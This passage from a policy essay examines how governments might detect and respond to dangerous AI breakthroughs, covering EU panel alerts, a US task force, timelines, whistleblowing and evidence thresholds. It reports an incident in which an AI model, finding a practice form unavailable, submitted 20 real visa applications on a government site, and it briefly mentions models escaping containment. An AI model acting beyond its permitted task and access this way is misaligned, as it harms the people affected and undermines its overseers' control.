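2. A simple majority of the members must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.
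4. If the AI Office goes ahead, the Commission informs a board of national representatives. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model and eventually require the firm to restrict or withdraw it.

Members who need more evidence can ask the Commission to get it from the firm, but a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

The Commission does not seem to have announced any alert so far. Its account of the panel's November 2026 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions questions that members contributed for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but it does not mention an alert. The panel could still have sent one confidentially.

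The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full powers to investigate a year later. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

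For the spin-off, an alert would probably be useless at first. A network that finds software flaws may not count as a general-purpose model. Even if it did, the Act's research exemption would probably cover it until its release. A panel member who knew about the firm in December might have to wait to issue an alert until the firm published the model in June, when anyone could download it. A program that only designed pathogens might never qualify as general-purpose. The member could still call the AI Office, which might achieve more than the formal procedure.

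### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has no equivalent of Article 90, but its arrangements are changing quickly. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting its 120-day work period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

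The force's mandate is mostly about incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a charter to review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and to recommend a stronger federal response under existing legal authorities. The charter also proposes examining whether to require reports of breaches and hacks by law, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It agreed to develop a way for laboratories to give "early warnings" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports.

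The spin-off would have no breach to report, because its method works as intended. The officials designing the process should define "other issues" to include surprising research results. But they have concentrated on the large developers, and have no agreement with a firm of 12 employees. In December the force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the president, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

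One of the force's first cases shows that months can pass between an incident and its disclosure, even when the developer is well known. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it in October, about five months after the first application. Officials reacted within days of the disclosure. The force soon demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices.

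Other companies have disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force first threatened companies that reported late. In November, its officials instead asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Limiting liability is probably better for early warning, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet.

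If the spin-off refused to cooperate, American officials could try powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to supply information about their business. The Commerce Department can require a particular firm to get a licence before exporting a technology, but American export rules, like British ones, generally exempt published research.

### How long it would take

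The EU's two-week deadline is the only fixed period in the estimates below. The rest are guesses, in weeks, assuming the firm cooperates and the EU's rules apply to it.

| Step | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the case to an office that can take it up | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Decide whether to take it up | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Obtain information and a copy of the model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 8 | 6 |
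| Agree on a measure and apply it | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 32 | 25 |

The firm plans to publish in about 26 weeks. On these guesses, Britain would finish five weeks early, the US one week early and the EU six weeks late. A refusal by the firm or a change of minister could easily use up the spare time.

Testing takes only six to eight weeks, and much of the remaining time is spent finding out who should handle the warning. A government could settle that in advance by naming one official who must take up any verified warning within a week, perhaps in the standing assessment body that the Turing Institute's security centre has proposed. Whittlestone and Clark argue for keeping monitoring inside government because the people measuring AI would then work more closely with the people making policy.

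### Reports from inside a firm

If the spin-off had stopped publishing, the first warning might have to come from an employee. Researchers today should have a better way to give a warning than writing to a national leader, as Georgy Flyorov did when he wrote to Stalin.

The existing options are mainly for reporting wrongdoing. The EU now has a confidential Whistleblower Tool for suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, but a doctoral student may not count as a worker. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but the spin-off would be far too small to count as a frontier developer. An employee who thought only that her colleagues had discovered something dangerous might have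 no violation to report and no obvious person to tell.

A channel for detecting new paradigms should therefore accept reports about research results as well as misconduct. It should be open to students, peer reviewers and the staff of cloud providers, and it should let officials ask anonymous sources follow-up questions. Some reports will come from rivals or people with a grudge, so all reports need the same checks as any other weak signal.

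### How much evidence to require

Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" about whether to act early or wait is easier to handle as a choice of threshold. Suppose that a measure costs C whether or not a danger is real, and prevents a loss of B if it is. The measure is worth taking if the probability of danger, p, is high enough:

p > C / B

A government needs much less evidence to justify a cheap measure than an expensive one. The invented costs and losses below show how much the thresholds could differ for the spin-off.

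| Response | What it would involve | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | An analyst follows the firm's papers, hiring and funding | £20,000 | £100 million | 0.02% |
| Test | A public laboratory trains small versions | £200,000 | £500 million | 0.04% |
| Request information | The firm explains its plans and shares its model in confidence | £500,000 | £500 million | 0.1% |
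| Secure | Officials help the firm to protect its model and tell software makers about flaws | £5 million | £1 billion | 0.5% |
| Restrict | The firm delays publication or limits who can use the method | £500 million, mostly in lost research | £5 billion | 10% |

In the illustrative testing programme, a claim that had passed the quick screen was 1.8% likely to be real. If a quarter of real breakthroughs were dangerous, the claim would be about 0.45% likely to be dangerous, which is enough to justify the first three responses and almost enough to justify the fourth. A claim that had also passed the laboratory test would be 45% likely to be real and 11% likely to be dangerous, which is only just enough to justify a restriction.

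Nobody knows the true costs, and if a restriction prevented half as much loss, its threshold would double to 20%. Measures also prevent less loss the later they are imposed. Once the spin-off has published its model, a restriction might prevent so little that it would not be worth imposing even if the danger were certain.

### The case for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments must track AI capabilities now because restraining AI may later become impractical. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. He therefore wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

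Barnett rates the arrival of new paradigms as "almost impossible" to reverse, since people can't unlearn a method. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late. At a minimum, he would require reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and protect whistleblowers. He also suggests interviewing researchers regularly and placing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US does at nuclear power stations.

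His plan for restraint relies on limits on training computation, and he acknowledges that a much more efficient paradigm could make those limits obsolete. Tracking chips would then do little about the spin-off, and tracking capabilities would matter more. But Barnett concedes that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, even for language models.

The main objection is that acting early on weak evidence would damage useful research. In 1978, at the request of the National Security Agency, the US government ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to keep his design for an encryption device secret. It withdrew the order within about two months, after protests. Public research on encryption later protected online banking and shopping, and a government that had suppressed the whole field would have left people less secure. A government that restricted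 all 51 or so claims that passed the quick screen in the illustrative year would be acting on about 50 false alarms. Researchers with real breakthroughs would also learn not to disclose them.

This is a good argument against early restrictions but a much weaker one against watching, testing and asking questions, which make up most of Barnett's advice on tracking capabilities. The difficult case is a firm that is about to publish a trained model, because nobody can take the model back once it is published. As a reasonable compromise, the government could pay the firm to wait 60 days while officials test the model. The firm could then publish unless officials found a serious danger.

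### Testing the warning system

A government can check whether any of this works before it needs it, most easily by replaying past cases. Analysts would receive a set of AI papers from 2017, with nothing published later, and choose which methods to follow up. The set would include the transformer paper and the paper on capsule networks, a design that Geoffrey Hinton's team introduced that October. Capsule networks caused considerable excitement but never displaced existing methods. The set needs many such failures to measure false alarms, because a team that flagged every paper would also find the transformer.

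Hindsight is hard to remove from a replay, because every AI specialist knows what became of the transformer, and any language model that helps with the scanning will have been trained on text about it. Organisers could disguise the names and use less famous cases, or recruit scientists from other fields. They should also have the analysts write a warning and give it to someone playing the minister, because a replay that ended at detection would leave out the stage that failed at Pearl Harbor.

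Exercises with planted signals avoid the problem of hindsight. Organisers could slip invented papers, job advertisements and chip orders into the material that analysts receive. They should not post fake papers publicly, because real researchers would waste time on them. Planting more signals gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If analysts found 8 out of 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Finding 24 out of 30 would narrow the range to between 61% and 92%.

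At least one exercise a year should continue until officials reach a decision, and it should involve real lawyers and a volunteer firm playing a company that won't answer emails. Holding it without notice in August, when many staff are on leave, would give a more realistic estimate of response time than a rehearsed day in a conference room.

The government should then publish the results, including hits, misses, false alarms and the delay at each step. It could hold back sensitive cases for a few years. To count misses, outsiders would need to list each year the methods that had turned out to matter, and the team would have to show when it first recorded each one. The team should also publish how often its warnings proved real, compared with the probabilities it gave them. If it gave 50 warnings a 10% chance of being real, about five should have been. If none were, its threshold for warning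 may be too low, and if 20 were, ministers have probably been acting too late.
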